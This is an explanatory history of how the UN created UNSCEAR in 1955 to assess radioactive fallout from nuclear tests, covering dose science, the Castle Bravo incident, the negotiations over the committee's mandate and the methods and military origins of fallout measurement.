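# UNSCEAR and the Intergovernmental Scientific Assessment of Radioactive Fallout

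## Why did radioactive fallout become a question for the United Nations?

The United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) is a group of scientists whom governments appoint to review the evidence on how much radiation people receive and how it affects them. The UN General Assembly created the committee on 3 December 1955, and its first full report came out in August 1958. That report is an early example of a scientific assessment, a formal review of existing evidence written for governments rather than for other scientists. The international reports on AI risk published since 2025 are recent examples.

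The United Nations created UNSCEAR in response to nuclear weapons testing. In the mid-1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were all exploding nuclear weapons in the open air, and radioactive material from the explosions was falling on countries that had no part in them.

### Fallout and dose

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms such as uranium (fission) or from joining light ones such as hydrogen (fusion). The fragments of split atoms, called fission products, are almost all radioactive. Hydrogen bombs also produce these fragments, because they need a fission bomb to start the fusion. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Biological Hazards of Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1957) put the output of a large "dirty" hydrogen bomb at about a thousand times that of the bombs dropped on Japan.

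Fallout is the part of this material that returns to the ground. How soon it returns depends on the size and height of the explosion. The Atomic Energy Commission (1956), the US agency that developed and tested American weapons, summarised the meteorologists' picture as follows:

- **Local fallout.** If the fireball touches the ground, 70 to 80 per cent of the remaining radioactivity comes down nearby. For a large weapon "nearby" can mean 300 miles or more.
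- **Tropospheric fallout.** Finer particles that stay in the lower atmosphere travel in a broad band around the latitude of the test. Most of them come down within about three weeks, unevenly, because rain washes them out.
- **Stratospheric fallout.** Explosions in the megaton range (equal to a million tons of TNT or more) push material into the stratosphere, where it stays for years before settling over the whole planet. The meteorologists estimated an average stay of ten years, give or take five. The Commission thought five more likely.

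Officials could mislead by not saying whether they meant local or worldwide fallout. The British Foreign Secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told Parliament in 1957 that Britain's coming tests would be high air bursts without heavy fallout. As the Federation of American Scientists pointed out, this was true only of local fallout, and exploding a large bomb high up increases the share of fallout that spreads around the world.

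The fission products strontium-90 and caesium-137 matter most in worldwide fallout because they last long enough to still be radioactive when they come down from the stratosphere. Strontium-90 loses half its radioactivity in about 28 years. It behaves chemically like calcium, so it passes from soil to plants to milk and then settles in bone, where it irradiates the bone and marrow. Caesium-137 lasts about as long and irradiates the whole body, including the reproductive organs, both from the ground and from food.

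The rem is a unit of radiation dose weighted for biological effect. One rem is 1,000 millirem (mrem), or 10 millisieverts in modern units. Many documents of the 1950s use the roentgen instead. For X-rays and gamma rays, one roentgen is roughly one rem. Everyone receives some radiation from cosmic rays, rocks and their own body. In 1956, American geneticists estimated this natural background at 4.3 roentgens by the age of thirty, or about 140 mrem a year.

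Radiation does two kinds of harm. Somatic harm affects the person exposed, causing radiation sickness after a very large dose, or leukaemia and other cancers, usually years later. Genetic harm comes from mutations in the reproductive cells and affects descendants, sometimes many generations later. Mutations also arise spontaneously, and nobody can tell whether a bomb test caused a particular one.

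### Is there a safe dose?

Fallout gave very small doses of radiation to very large numbers of people, so estimates of the harm depended on what one assumed about small doses. The linear no-threshold assumption is that harm is proportional to dose all the way down to zero, while the threshold assumption is that doses below some level do no harm.

The estimated number of cancers from fallout depends heavily on whether harm is proportional to dose or begins only above a threshold. Suppose, using invented round numbers, that a dose of 100 rem causes cancer in one person in a hundred. If harm is proportional to dose, then 100 mrem, a thousandth as much, causes cancer in one person in 100,000. No individual would notice this risk, but it would mean 30,000 cancers among three billion people. If there is a threshold at 10 rem, the same 100 mrem causes none.

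Experts had at first assumed that radiation was harmless below some threshold. Lindee, Rentetzi and Creager (2025), in *Nuclear Risk, Radiation Protection, and International Regulation*, trace this view to industrial hygiene, where toxicologists set limits for chemicals on the assumption that lower exposures were harmless. In 1946 the American body that set radiation standards began to replace the term "tolerance dose" with "permissible dose", implicitly admitting that it could not certify any level as safe. By the mid-1950s geneticists agreed that mutations had no threshold. It was still unclear whether cancer had one, which Jolly (2004), in *Thresholds of uncertainty*, treats as one of the two fundamental questions of the fallout controversy.

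Estimates published by a panel of the Federation of American Scientists in 1957 could support opposite views of the danger from fallout. The panel estimated that testing at the current rate would add about a thirtieth to the natural radiation dose to the reproductive organs, as much as a family would receive by moving from sea level to a house at 1,000 feet. The same estimate implied that the weapons already exploded would cause at least thousands of deaths through inherited damage, and more likely tens of thousands. The panel considered neither statement extreme. It also estimated that all tests up to the end of 1956 would cause 60,000 cases of leukaemia and bone cancer, but only if harm was proportional to dose. It expected people who thought testing vital to national security to call such hazards "negligible", and people who wanted a test ban to call them "alarming".

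### Castle Bravo and the Lucky Dragon

Few people outside the laboratories followed these questions before 1 March 1954, when the United States exploded a hydrogen device, code-named Castle Bravo, on a reef at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, which it administered under UN trusteeship. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) gives the yield as 15 megatons, compared with the 6 that planners had expected. The explosion threw up pulverised coral, which fell as radioactive ash on inhabited atolls to the east. American forces evacuated 236 islanders and 28 of their own personnel, but did not reach the people of Rongelap, 110 miles away, for two days. A history by the US Defense Department's Defense Threat Reduction Agency describes Bravo as the only American test to cause prompt harm to civilian populations.

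The ash also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon* (*Fukuryu Maru*), with 23 men aboard. The boat was 14 miles outside the danger area the US Navy had marked out, and the crew had received no warning. They were already ill when they reached their home port of Yaizu on 14 March, and a Japanese newspaper broke the story two days later. Later research put their dose at 290 roentgens, compared with the 3.9 the Atomic Energy Commission allowed its own staff. One crew member, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September of a liver ailment that the radiation may have made worse.

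Part of the catch had already gone to market, and Japanese inspectors searched for radioactive tuna. The Japanese press called the dust *shi no hai*, "ashes of death". The historian Toshihiro Higuchi told the magazine Distillations that Bravo made people realise contamination could reach their food, water and air, far from any target.

### Why the Commission's reassurances failed

The Commission's first announcement, ten days after the explosion, described a routine test in which some people had unexpectedly received "some radioactivity". Its chairman, Lewis Strauss, gave a fuller account on 31 March in *Statement by Lewis L. Strauss* (Strauss, 1954). He blamed the exposures on a shift in the wind and said that the *Lucky Dragon* "must have been well within the danger area". He attributed the fishermen's skin lesions to chemicals in the coral rather than to radioactivity. He said that the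 islanders had looked "well and happy" to him and that the only contaminated fish were those in the boat's own hold. He described fallout in the United States as "far below the levels which could be harmful in any way".

Some of this was defensible. Doses in the continental United States were small, and American doctors had not yet had proper access to the fishermen. But the claim about the boat's position was wrong, and files published by the National Security Archive show that officials withheld bad news. In May the Commission's medical division thought it "unwise to assume at this point that all will recover", and asked a congressional committee to keep that assessment quiet. In July a food inspector reported that a West Coast cannery had found three radioactive tuna from Japan, and the State Department decided not to tell even its own embassy in Tokyo.

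Secrecy did further damage. Japanese doctors wanted to know what the ash contained to treat their patients, but the American specialists refused to tell them because the debris's composition could reveal the weapon's design. The Commission did not publish its own account of the fallout pattern until February 1955, in a report that Strauss (1955) introduced.

A conflict of interest lay behind these errors. The Commission was producing the fallout while telling the world it was harmless. Lindee and colleagues describe this reassurance as a standing policy, driven by officials' fear that public alarm about radiation would weaken national security. When scientists objected, including some who had worked closely with the Commission, it dismissed their objections as "emotionalism within segments of the scientific community".

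Other governments had even less reason to take its word. On 2 April 1954 the Indian Prime Minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a standstill agreement on tests. On 20 April representatives of the Marshall Islanders petitioned the United Nations to have the explosions stopped or, failing that, made safer. India's delegate, Krishna Menon, questioned whether a state could lawfully test weapons in a UN trust territory. Japan asked the United States to move its tests as far away as possible. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected a moratorium because they believed it would let the Soviet Union catch up militarily. By the end of 1954 fallout was a dispute between states, and part of that dispute was on the UN's agenda.

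### The American and British studies of June 1956

The United States and Britain each turned to their scientists in the spring of 1955, some months before the General Assembly acted. The US National Academy of Sciences, which is independent of the government, used money from the Rockefeller Foundation to bring together about a hundred scientists in six panels. In Britain, the Prime Minister directed the Medical Research Council, a government body, to appoint a panel under its secretary, Sir Harold Himsworth. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Critique of British Medical Research Council* dates that instruction to 29 March 1955. The American and British reports both came out on 12 June 1956.

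The American geneticists held that any amount of radiation reaching the reproductive cells could cause harmful mutations. They recommended that the average person receive no more than 10 roentgens from man-made sources by the age of thirty. Medical X-rays already accounted for about 3 roentgens. Fallout would add about 0.1 (range 0.02 to 0.5) if testing continued at the rate of the previous five years. In its press release, the National Academy of Sciences (1956) stated that testing had not raised radiation to biologically dangerous levels and would not do so if it continued at the same rate.

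Himsworth's panel took much the same view of the present but was more uneasy about the future. It expected no detectable ill effects from the strontium-90 then in people's bones. But if the rate of testing rose, and especially if countries exploded more hydrogen bombs, levels might begin to harm a small number of people within the lifetime of some already living. Hansard (1956), the record of debates in the British Parliament, reports that Edith Summerskill, for the opposition, called the passage "a most serious warning" and wanted controls on testing leading to abolition. Richard Fort, on the government side, answered that strontium in bone was about a thousandth of the level permitted for radiation workers, and that the hazards had turned out smaller than people had feared. Hansard also records that the health minister had asked Summerskill a week earlier not to "exaggerate" the report.

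The Academy's study only partly deserved its great reputation for detachment. Academy scientists had negotiated the work carefully with the Atomic Energy Commission and the Medical Research Council. Shields Warren, who chaired the panel on bodily harm, had run the Commission's biology and medicine division until 1952. Agreement among the geneticists was also fragile. *Of Epistemes and Insects* describes how they split over whether the total damage from mutations could be expressed as a loss of evolutionary fitness, and settled on a compromise text. Some of the scientists who took part later became dissatisfied with the result.

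These dealings weaken the argument that two separate inquiries had reached the same answer, though they do not make the findings wrong. Strauss used that argument in July 1956, when he wrote to President Eisenhower's disarmament adviser that the reports agreed well given "the independence of the two studies". The Atomic Energy Commission's accompanying analysis called the American report "totally reassuring" on weapons testing. The State Department's *Critique of the Report of the National Academy of Sciences* (1956), with the same analysis, went out to every US embassy.

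### What a national report could not settle

A government that distrusted the Atomic Energy Commission had little reason to trust a study that the Commission had helped to shape and then circulated as good news. Americans had written one report and Britons the other, and both countries were testing nuclear weapons. The Indian government published its own study, *Nuclear Explosions and their Effects*, in 1956, and the Science Council of Japan issued two volumes totalling 1,824 pages, but nobody had the standing to judge which of these reports was right.

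The available evidence was not enough to settle the disagreement either. According to *Hazards of ionising radiation*, a later history of the field, the two reports of June 1956 made clear that nobody could yet quantify the risk. Averages from one country could also be misleading elsewhere. The Federation of American Scientists noted that the usual strontium estimates assumed a typical American diet with plenty of milk, and that people who got their calcium mainly from vegetables would take up about twice as much strontium. People who ate only food grown in certain calcium-poor soils, such as some in Wales, might take up forty times the average.

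Fallout also raised a question of consent that even perfect measurements could not settle. A patient accepts an X-ray because the doctor expects it to do more good than harm. The Federation of American Scientists argued that a "permissible" dose of fallout made sense only on similar terms, if the people exposed, or their representatives, accepted the harm in return for some advantage. It doubted that everyone outside the testing countries would agree. An American or British panel that estimated the harm to children in Japan or India could not consent to it for them.

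## How was the committee created, and what was it allowed to do?

In March 1955 the Federation of American Scientists asked the US government to propose a UN commission on the dangers of bomb tests. Under its plan, described in *FAS Proposes Study* (1955), the commission would measure the contamination from tests, evaluate scientific opinion on its biological and genetic effects, agree on a danger threshold, and recommend how to stay below it. Nine months later the General Assembly created UNSCEAR, but gave it no power to set a threshold or make recommendations about testing. During those months, governments argued over what the committee could study, whose measurements it could use, and who would sit on it.

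### The proposals of 1955

On 22 June 1955, the US government announced a narrower proposal, under which the United Nations would pool the world's knowledge of how radiation affects health. Britain welcomed it two weeks later. Anthony Nutting, a Foreign Office minister, promised in an answer printed in Hansard (1955) that any UN study could use the report the Medical Research Council was preparing.

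India then made its own request, and the Assembly put the two on its agenda as two parts of one item. The American part concerned the "co-ordination" of information about radiation and human health and did not mention bombs, while the Indian part concerned the "dissemination" of information, including information on "experimental explosions of thermo-nuclear bombs".

Sweden had been one of the first governments to suggest an international study. In a speech to the Assembly published by the United Nations (1955), its delegate welcomed both requests but wanted the data analysed and evaluated as well as exchanged, with conclusions that people could readily understand. Sweden also wanted an "unprejudiced" investigation of the radiation from nuclear explosions in particular.

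The United States had already judged its own tests safe, stating in the memorandum supporting its request (document A/2931) that "properly safeguarded nuclear testing does not constitute a threat to human health". India's delegate, Krishna Menon, quoted this statement on 4 November in the First Committee, the Assembly's political and security committee (United Nations, *First Committee, 780th Meeting*, 1955). He rejected the argument that people were safe because they had always lived with some radiation. They had adapted to the natural level, he argued, and a rise above it might still harm them, just as a change in temperature could. He added that even those who thought the present level harmless could not guarantee that it would stay the same.

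Other supporters of the American proposal made less certain statements than those in the memorandum. Two days earlier, Sir Percy Spender of Australia had told the same committee that there was apparently no cause for alarm so far. But he added in the United Nations' *First Committee, 777th Meeting* (1955) that accepting this without discussion would hardly be justifiable, and that a hundred years might pass before anyone could assess the genetic effects.

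The draft resolution under discussion came from Australia, Canada, Denmark, Iceland, Norway, Sweden, Britain and the United States, which are listed in the catalogue entry for India's amendments, the United Nations' *Effects of atomic radiation* (1955). India, the Soviet Union, Indonesia and Syria, and a group of Latin American countries proposed changes.

### A scientific committee of governments

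Menon complained that Britain had introduced the word "scientific" into the debate, and said he preferred the original American suggestion. He argued that the body delegates were describing would not be a scientific committee in the full sense. Sir Pierson Dixon, for Britain, replied that eminent scientists would serve only if they were assured that the work would be essentially scientific. The word stayed, and Menon soon stopped objecting strongly, assuming that the committee would not be an academic body pursuing science for its own sake.

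The draft also asked each government to appoint "one scientist". India wanted "scientists", arguing that one person could not cover the whole field and would have to choose colleagues without the government's authority. Dixon feared that this would make the committee unwieldy. Canada had already suggested letting the scientists bring alternates and consultants. The Assembly kept one representative per country and adopted Canada's suggestion.

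The members would be scientists, but they would represent their governments. The United States and Britain insisted on this in December, when the Assembly's budget committee voted to pay the members' travel and subsistence, an estimated $43,000. James Wadsworth, for the United States, objected that the payments might make the scientists look like advisers to the Secretary-General or individuals serving in a personal capacity. In the United Nations' *550th Plenary Meeting* (1955) he described UNSCEAR as "a governmental body". Dixon agreed and wanted governments to pay these expenses.

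The two countries therefore used both descriptions of the committee. When Latin American delegations asked for more seats, Wadsworth answered that scientific effectiveness had to come first in a body that would not deal with political questions. When the question was whom the members answered to, he stressed that governments appointed them. These positions are compatible, since a government can appoint an able scientist and let that person work without interference, but nothing in the arrangement required a government to do so.

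### Collating reports or judging them

India wanted the committee to collectively evaluate the reports it received, which was close to what Sweden had asked for in the general debate. Britain opposed this. Dixon said experience had shown that even geneticists from one country found it hard to agree. He said the committee should first establish the facts, and should judge only how scientifically useful each report was.

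Dixon had a point, as the split among the American geneticists showed within a year. But his argument also favoured the countries that were testing, because each government could go on citing its own report if nobody combined the national reports into one judgement.

The sponsors kept the narrower wording, so the committee was to evaluate each report "to determine its usefulness". This was a weak limit, because scientists can hardly decide whether a report is useful without deciding whether it is right, and Dixon himself wanted terms flexible enough for new tasks. On 28 November a British minister, Robin Turton, said the committee's job was to "receive, collate, evaluate and publish" information, and he mentioned no limit on the evaluating (Hansard, 1955).

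### Whose data could the committee use?

Under the draft, the committee would receive information from member states of the United Nations or its specialised agencies, such as the World Health Organization. This excluded the People's Republic of China, because the rival government on Taiwan, the Republic of China, held China's seat.

India and the Soviet Union proposed deleting the restriction. Menon argued that radiation was like the weather or an epidemic, and that a world-wide survey could not leave out part of the world. Vasily Kuznetsov, for the Soviet Union, made the same case and gave the example of China, a vast area from which the committee would get no measurements. Dixon replied that this was a United Nations inquiry and had to respect the organisation's decisions about who represented whom.

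The First Committee rejected the change. Menon tried again in the full Assembly on 3 December with two small amendments. One would have let the committee receive any information "furnished to it", and the other would have removed the limit on who received its documents. He insisted that neither had anything to do with admitting new members. Wadsworth said the amendments reopened political questions the Assembly had already settled. The Assembly rejected the amendment on receiving data by 28 votes to 21, with 8 abstentions, and the amendment on distribution by 30 to 22, with 7 abstentions.

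India and the Soviet Union had the better argument on the science, because the committee could have judged Chinese data on their merits without recognising the government that produced them. The rule's effect is visible in the committee's first annual report, the United Nations' *Premier rapport annuel du Comité scientifique pour l'étude des effets des radiations* (1956). It lists submissions from Switzerland and West Germany, which belonged to specialised agencies but not to the United Nations. It also lists one from the Republic of China, but none from the People's Republic.

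### Tests and weapons

The Soviet Union wanted the resolution to treat weapons tests separately from other sources of radiation. Kuznetsov argued that people could readily control the radiation from peaceful uses of atomic energy, and likened it to a fan and a nuclear explosion to a hurricane. Dixon saw no reason to distinguish the two sources, because a mutation mattered equally whether it came from fallout or from a peaceful use.

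Dixon was right that tissue responds to the dose, regardless of the radiation's purpose. Kuznetsov was also right that the sources differ in who can control them and who agrees to the exposure. Comparing fallout with medical X-rays, a much larger source, also makes fallout look small. The sponsors prevailed, and the Assembly asked the committee to study all ionising radiation, with fallout as one part.

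The Soviet Union also wanted the Assembly to urge states towards a ban on nuclear weapons, beginning with an end to tests. Indonesia and Syria submitted their own amendment on tests. India had not proposed a halt in this debate, but Menon said he was bound to support the Indonesian and Syrian text because it matched the position India had always held. Britain voted against both proposals, arguing that military questions were out of place, and the United States held that weapons were a matter for the UN Disarmament Commission. Neither proposal became part of the resolution. On 3 December Kuznetsov called it a serious weakness that the Assembly was taking no stand on the many requests to stop testing, but said the Soviet Union supported the resolution anyway.

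Another Soviet amendment would have had the committee collect information on protection against radiation and on treating radiation sickness. Dixon objected that the World Health Organization and the International Labour Office already did this work. Kuznetsov replied that other bodies were also studying radiation, and that nobody took this as a reason not to have the committee. The amendment failed.

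India won some smaller points. The sponsors removed the words "if appropriate" from the clause on yearly reports, so the committee would have to report every year. They also agreed to send the committee the records of the Assembly's debate. Menon dropped his request that the committee consider "other relevant matters".

### From eleven members to fifteen

The eight sponsors proposed eleven members. Ecuador's delegate pointed out that four of the seats went to "Anglo-Saxon" countries and only one to Latin America. Brazil was chosen for that seat because it had been on the advisory committee for a UN conference on atomic energy in Geneva earlier that year. Argentina complained that the committee would have no Spanish-speaking member.

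Menon warned against an "oligarchy" in atomic energy and argued that countries not committed in the field might be the best qualified to examine the facts. India proposed adding Egypt and Mexico, and the Soviet Union proposed the People's Republic of China and Romania.

The United States and Britain opposed any enlargement. Dixon suggested that countries without a seat might lend experts to a neighbour that had one, as Denmark expected to do with Sweden. But the twenty Latin American countries, which usually voted with the Americans and British, made up a third of the Assembly's sixty members. They jointly proposed adding Argentina, Belgium, Egypt and Mexico, and the First Committee agreed.

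| Nuclear weapons in 1955 | In the original eleven | Added in November 1955 |
|---|---|---|
| Had them | Soviet Union, United Kingdom, United States | none |
| Doing research towards them | France, Sweden | none |
| Neither | Australia, Brazil, Canada, Czechoslovakia, India, Japan | Argentina, Belgium, Egypt, Mexico |

France exploded its first bomb in 1960, and Sweden gave up its programme later that decade. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974. Australia had no bomb, but Britain was testing its own there. Japan was not yet a member of the United Nations, so the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to invite its government.

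The new seats gave the committee a wider range of countries but did not make it neutral between the blocs. The United States and nine states with which it had defence treaties held ten of the fifteen seats. The Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia held two, and India, Egypt and Sweden, which belonged to neither bloc, held the other three.

### The mandate in resolution 913 (X)

The First Committee approved the amended draft unanimously on 7 November. The full Assembly adopted it without a vote on 3 December 1955, as resolution 913 (X). It gave the committee these tasks:

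- to receive and assemble governments' reports on levels of radiation in the environment, and on observations and experiments about its effects on "man and his environment";
- to recommend uniform methods for collecting samples and measuring their radioactivity;
- to compile the reports on levels, and to review and collate the reports on effects, evaluating the usefulness of each;
- to report on its progress every year and, by 1 July 1958, to produce a summary of what it had received, with its evaluations and suggestions for further research;
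- to send documents and evaluations to the Secretary-General for publication.

The committee could recommend standards only for laboratory technique, so that strontium measurements from Tokyo and London would be comparable. It could not set a limit on strontium in children's bones. The Assembly also did not ask it to advise on whether testing should continue or how to protect people. Half a century later, the UN Information Service's *United Nations Scientific Body still Tracks Radiation 50 Years on* (2006) described the mandate in the same terms, saying that the committee assesses radiation levels and effects and leaves protection and policy to others.

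The committee also had no means of making its own measurements. Carlos Romulo of the Philippines had suggested a UN monitoring service with posts wherever national data left gaps, but did not press the idea, for the sake of harmony. He also asked whether the testing powers might invite the committee to watch their explosions, on a reciprocal basis. The Assembly adopted neither idea. It called on "all concerned" to make their data available, but could not compel anyone to comply.

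With a stronger mandate, the committee would probably have lost some of its most important members. The United States would not accept a resolution against testing, and without the Americans the committee would have lacked the largest body of fallout data. The narrow terms let governments that disagreed about the bomb serve together, but also kept the committee from answering the question that had led most of them to take part.

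### What the governments wanted

Wadsworth said publicly that the world needed knowledge of radiation in terms everyone could understand if it was to enjoy the full benefits of the peaceful atom. The American memorandum shows that his government also expected the facts to be reassuring. Outside the government, the *Washington Star* had been blunter about the advantages in March, when it backed the Federation of American Scientists' plan partly because the plan could win the United States favour in countries that misunderstood its tests.

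In June 1955, the month of the UN proposal, President Eisenhower approved the conclusion that a moratorium on hydrogen bomb tests was against American interests, except as part of a comprehensive disarmament agreement with safeguards. The timing is consistent with the Americans having proposed a study to avoid a test ban, but Eisenhower's decision does not show that he saw the committee as a substitute for a moratorium.

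A conversation in May 1955 may also help explain the "one scientist" clause. Hall's *Memorandum for the Files* records Henry Cabot Lodge, the US ambassador to the United Nations, discussing the planned International Atomic Energy Agency. Lodge described his difficulties with Menon and wanted India to understand that it should send a scientist to the agency's governing body. He also thought Brazil could be counted on to support the United States. The conversation was about a different organisation, but Lodge may well have had the same hopes for the radiation committee a few months later.

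Britain said it wanted to establish the facts in a field that Dixon called "particularly vulnerable to speculation". He worried that the public would misunderstand alarming statements and turn against atomic energy in general. Britain was also preparing its own hydrogen bomb tests, which gave it a reason to keep the question of a ban out of the resolution. Dixon did not mention the coming tests when he argued that military questions were irrelevant.

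Menon repeatedly denied any political motive and described India's approach as humanitarian, but he also said in the same debate that India wanted the tests to stop. On 29 March 1956, six days after UNSCEAR ended its first session, he led an attempt in the UN Trusteeship Council to outlaw the coming American tests in the Marshall Islands. According to a wire report kept in US government files, *Item from the News Ticker* (1956), he charged that earlier tests had raised the radioactivity of the seawater by 10 per cent. The council approved the tests over Indian and Soviet objections. India probably hoped that an international study would strengthen its case, which would explain why it worked so hard for a collective judgement and for members outside the nuclear powers. That hope is consistent with a humanitarian motive, since a government that believed fallout was dangerous would have wanted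 both a study and a ban.

The Soviet Union was the most open about its purpose. Kuznetsov told the First Committee that all the Soviet proposals were meant to prohibit nuclear weapons and confine atomic energy to peaceful uses. His campaign for a Chinese seat also served an ally. The Soviet Union kept testing during the debate. On 23 November, between the First Committee's vote and the Assembly's, Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission announced that the Soviet Union had just set off its largest explosion so far, in the megaton range. Three days later, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev confirmed the test in a speech in Bangalore, India.

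### The first session

The committee first met at UN headquarters in New York from 14 to 23 March 1956. It elected C. E. Eddy of Australia as chairman and Carlos Chagas, a Brazilian biophysicist, as vice-chairman. Eddy died before the second session that October, when Chagas succeeded him and Zénon Bacq of Belgium became vice-chairman.

Most of the first session went on organising the work, which the members divided into five subjects:

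1. genetics;
2. the effects of radiation from outside the body and from radioactive substances absorbed into it;
3. natural background radiation;
4. medical and occupational exposure;
5. contamination of the environment.

Fallout came under the last heading, together with radioactive waste, because the Assembly had decided to treat all sources alike. This approach also affected what the committee produced. At its second session, the members drafted a letter to medical journals about doctors' responsibility in using X-rays. The letter made sense because X-rays were the largest man-made source of exposure in some countries, but neither Nehru nor the Marshall Islanders had asked the United Nations to look into X-rays.

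The committee also studied the bomb tests. Its 1956 list of the questions it was studying most closely began with strontium-90: how much there was in the stratosphere, in air, soil and water, in foods that supply calcium, and in human bones, especially those of children. The committee needed measurements from many countries to answer such questions, and on 9 April 1956 its secretary wrote to governments to tell them what it had decided at its first session.

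## Where did the committee's data come from, and who controlled them?

UNSCEAR had no laboratory or collecting stations of its own. It worked from papers sent by governments and a few international organisations, and had received more than 200 by the middle of 1958. Many dealt with X-rays, natural radiation or experiments on animals. For fallout, the committee depended mainly on American and British measurements, which came from networks that had grown out of efforts to detect other countries' bombs.

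### How laboratories caught fallout

Collectors in New York City picked up about 39 millicuries of strontium-90 per square mile between February 1954 and the end of 1957, according to the US Atomic Energy Commission's *Contamination from Weapon Tests* (1958). A millicurie is the amount of a radioactive substance in which 37 million atoms decay every second. Thirty-nine millicuries of strontium-90 weigh less than a third of a milligram.

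The simplest collector was gummed film, a sticky sheet with about a square foot exposed to the sky. Station staff left it out for 24 hours and sent it to the Commission's Health and Safety Laboratory in New York, where technicians burned it to ash and counted the beta particles (fast electrons) the ash emitted. In a temperate climate with moderate rain, film held only about 63 per cent of what a high-walled pot would catch, so the technicians scaled the count up. Where much of the fallout came down with snow, film could hold a far smaller share.

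The laboratory counted the radioactivity of all the fission products on the film together, then had to calculate the strontium-90 share from the age of the debris. The activity of mixed fission products falls roughly tenfold for each sevenfold increase in age, while strontium-90 barely decays over a few months. For the same count, debris seven weeks old therefore contains about ten times as much strontium-90 as debris one week old.

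At first the laboratory assumed that each day's fallout came from the most recent test. This became less accurate as old debris built up in the stratosphere. For samples after May 1956, the laboratory treated fallout as a mixture from all tests to date, using an estimate of the fission products each explosion had produced. Outsiders could not easily check that calculation because the governments that exploded the weapons kept most of the figures secret.

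The Commission tested the new method against chemical analysis of pots at the same places, over periods of 7 to 14 months ending in June 1957:

| Place | Film estimate (millicuries of strontium-90 per square mile) | Pot analysis (same units) | Film divided by pot |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | 12.3 | 13.7 | 0.90 |
| Pittsburgh | 12.1 | 10.6 | 1.14 |
| Chicago | 6.3 | 4.6 | 1.37 |
| Salt Lake City | 15.1 | 9.1 | 1.66 |
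| Los Angeles | 3.5 | 3.1 | 1.13 |
| Hiroshima | 5.6 | 3.7 | 1.51 |
| Nagasaki | 6.7 | 5.5 | 1.22 |

Single months varied much more. In Nagasaki the film estimate ranged from 0.64 to 5.5 times the pot figure.

The pots were open stainless-steel vessels left outside for a month to collect dust and rain. Chemists measured the strontium-90 in the residue directly. The Commission had 13 pot stations in the continental United States and 17 elsewhere. Pots were more reliable than film but still imprecise. In many weeks of 1954 and 1955 the New York reading was no larger than its margin of error, and the city's two readings for July 1957 were 1.22 and 0.46 millicuries per square mile.

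Film and pots collected only the fallout that came down after they were put out. To include earlier fallout, laboratories took soil samples and dissolved the strontium out with hydrochloric acid. The Commission considered this the best way to measure accumulated fallout, but poor drainage or packed earth could make a sample unrepresentative. It took yearly samples at 17 American airports, which it had chosen without consulting soil scientists, and later suspected that a few of the sites were unsuitable. Some early analyses used ammonium acetate instead of acid, which helped in studying how much strontium plants could take up but did not measure the total deposit.

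Air filters, on the ground or carried to high altitude, measured the concentration of debris in the air, not the amount that landed. Norwegian scientists found that around Oslo the deposit was roughly proportional to airborne activity multiplied by rainfall. Chance also affected daily readings. Brazilian scientists traced one surprisingly high value to a single large, very radioactive particle.

Laboratories analysed milk, other foods and human bone to find out what people absorbed. They reported the results in strontium units, each equal to one micromicrocurie (a millionth of a millionth of a curie) of strontium-90 per gram of calcium. Milk was a poor guide wherever people drank little of it. Bone was the most direct evidence, but the level in bone depended on when the person was born as well as when the sample was taken, so results from adults were little help in judging children's exposure.

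### Separating the strontium

To analyse milk, food or bone, chemists burned the sample to ash and dissolved the ash in acid. They added a weighed amount of ordinary strontium and calculated their losses from the fraction they recovered. The hardest step was removing calcium, which is chemically similar to strontium but was far more plentiful in the sample. One common method used concentrated nitric acid, in which strontium nitrate stays solid while calcium nitrate dissolves. Canadian chemists sent UNSCEAR a procedure that used ion-exchange resins.

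The purified strontium could still contain strontium-89, another fission product, with a half-life of about 50 days. No chemical step could separate the two forms of strontium, so the chemists waited about two weeks for the strontium-90 to build up a steady amount of its radioactive decay product, yttrium-90, which they could extract and count by itself. Strontium-89 decays into non-radioactive yttrium, which did not affect the count.

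All this made results slow to arrive and easy to get wrong. The US Atomic Energy Commission remarked that laboratories in different countries varied widely in technical competence. Many laboratories avoided the chemistry and calculated strontium from total activity, as the Americans did with film. Norwegian scientists did this for most of their samples and checked a few chemically.

### Networks built to detect bombs

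Most of the equipment and expertise came from military programmes. The historian Nestor Herran traces their development in a chapter of *Living in a Nuclear World* (2022), edited by Bensaude-Vincent, Boudia and Sato. In late 1943 General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project, asked the physicist Luis Alvarez for a way to detect German nuclear work from a distance. Alvarez decided to search for xenon-133, a radioactive gas that reactors release. Aircraft looked for it over Germany in the autumn of 1944 and found no sign of an advanced programme. During American tests in the Marshall Islands in 1948, the military compared sonar, seismographs and radiation counters, and concluded that radioactive debris was the most promising way to detect a distant explosion. The American detection network and a similar British one detected the first Soviet test, of 29 August 1949.

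Military planners also wanted to know how many nuclear weapons they could use before the fallout seriously threatened health. In 1951, a secret American study, Project Gabriel, identified strontium-90 as a particular danger. The Atomic Energy Commission then expanded the work as Project Sunshine, under the chemist Willard Libby, one of its commissioners. Its staff gathered human bone, milk, soil, water and air from many countries as well as from the United States. Herran considers the project the first global survey of radioactive contamination. The American government declassified the data in 1956, under pressure from public anxiety about fallout.

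UNSCEAR received *Project Sunshine Bulletin No. 12*, which gave results since December 1955 for bone, food, soil, rain and air. It also received a summary of the Health and Safety Laboratory's strontium work going back to 1951. The committee could use whatever the Commission submitted, but it had no right to inspect the laboratories or ask for unpublished records.

Some other countries' networks were also partly military. Britain had 19 stations, 6 at home and 13 overseas, which contributed to the Anglo-American surveillance network. A British paper for UNSCEAR reported strontium and caesium in rainwater from what appear to be the same 19. The Norwegian stations at Tromsø and Bodø belonged to the American network for detecting Soviet tests, and Norway's defence research establishment ran 12 more. In Sweden the national defence research institute ran 5 of the 18 stations, and a civilian institute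 ran the rest. In West Germany and Ireland the weather services did the monitoring.

The same sample could serve both weapons intelligence and health monitoring. The mix of fission products in rainwater helps show how old the debris is and what sort of bomb produced it, while the strontium in the same rainwater ends up in milk. A government could therefore publish its strontium results and keep secret what it had learned about a rival's weapons. Responsibility for monitoring shifted gradually. In 1956 American civil defence officials set up a Radiation Alert Network to warn of nuclear attack, and in 1959 the government transferred it to the health department.

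### What each country supplied

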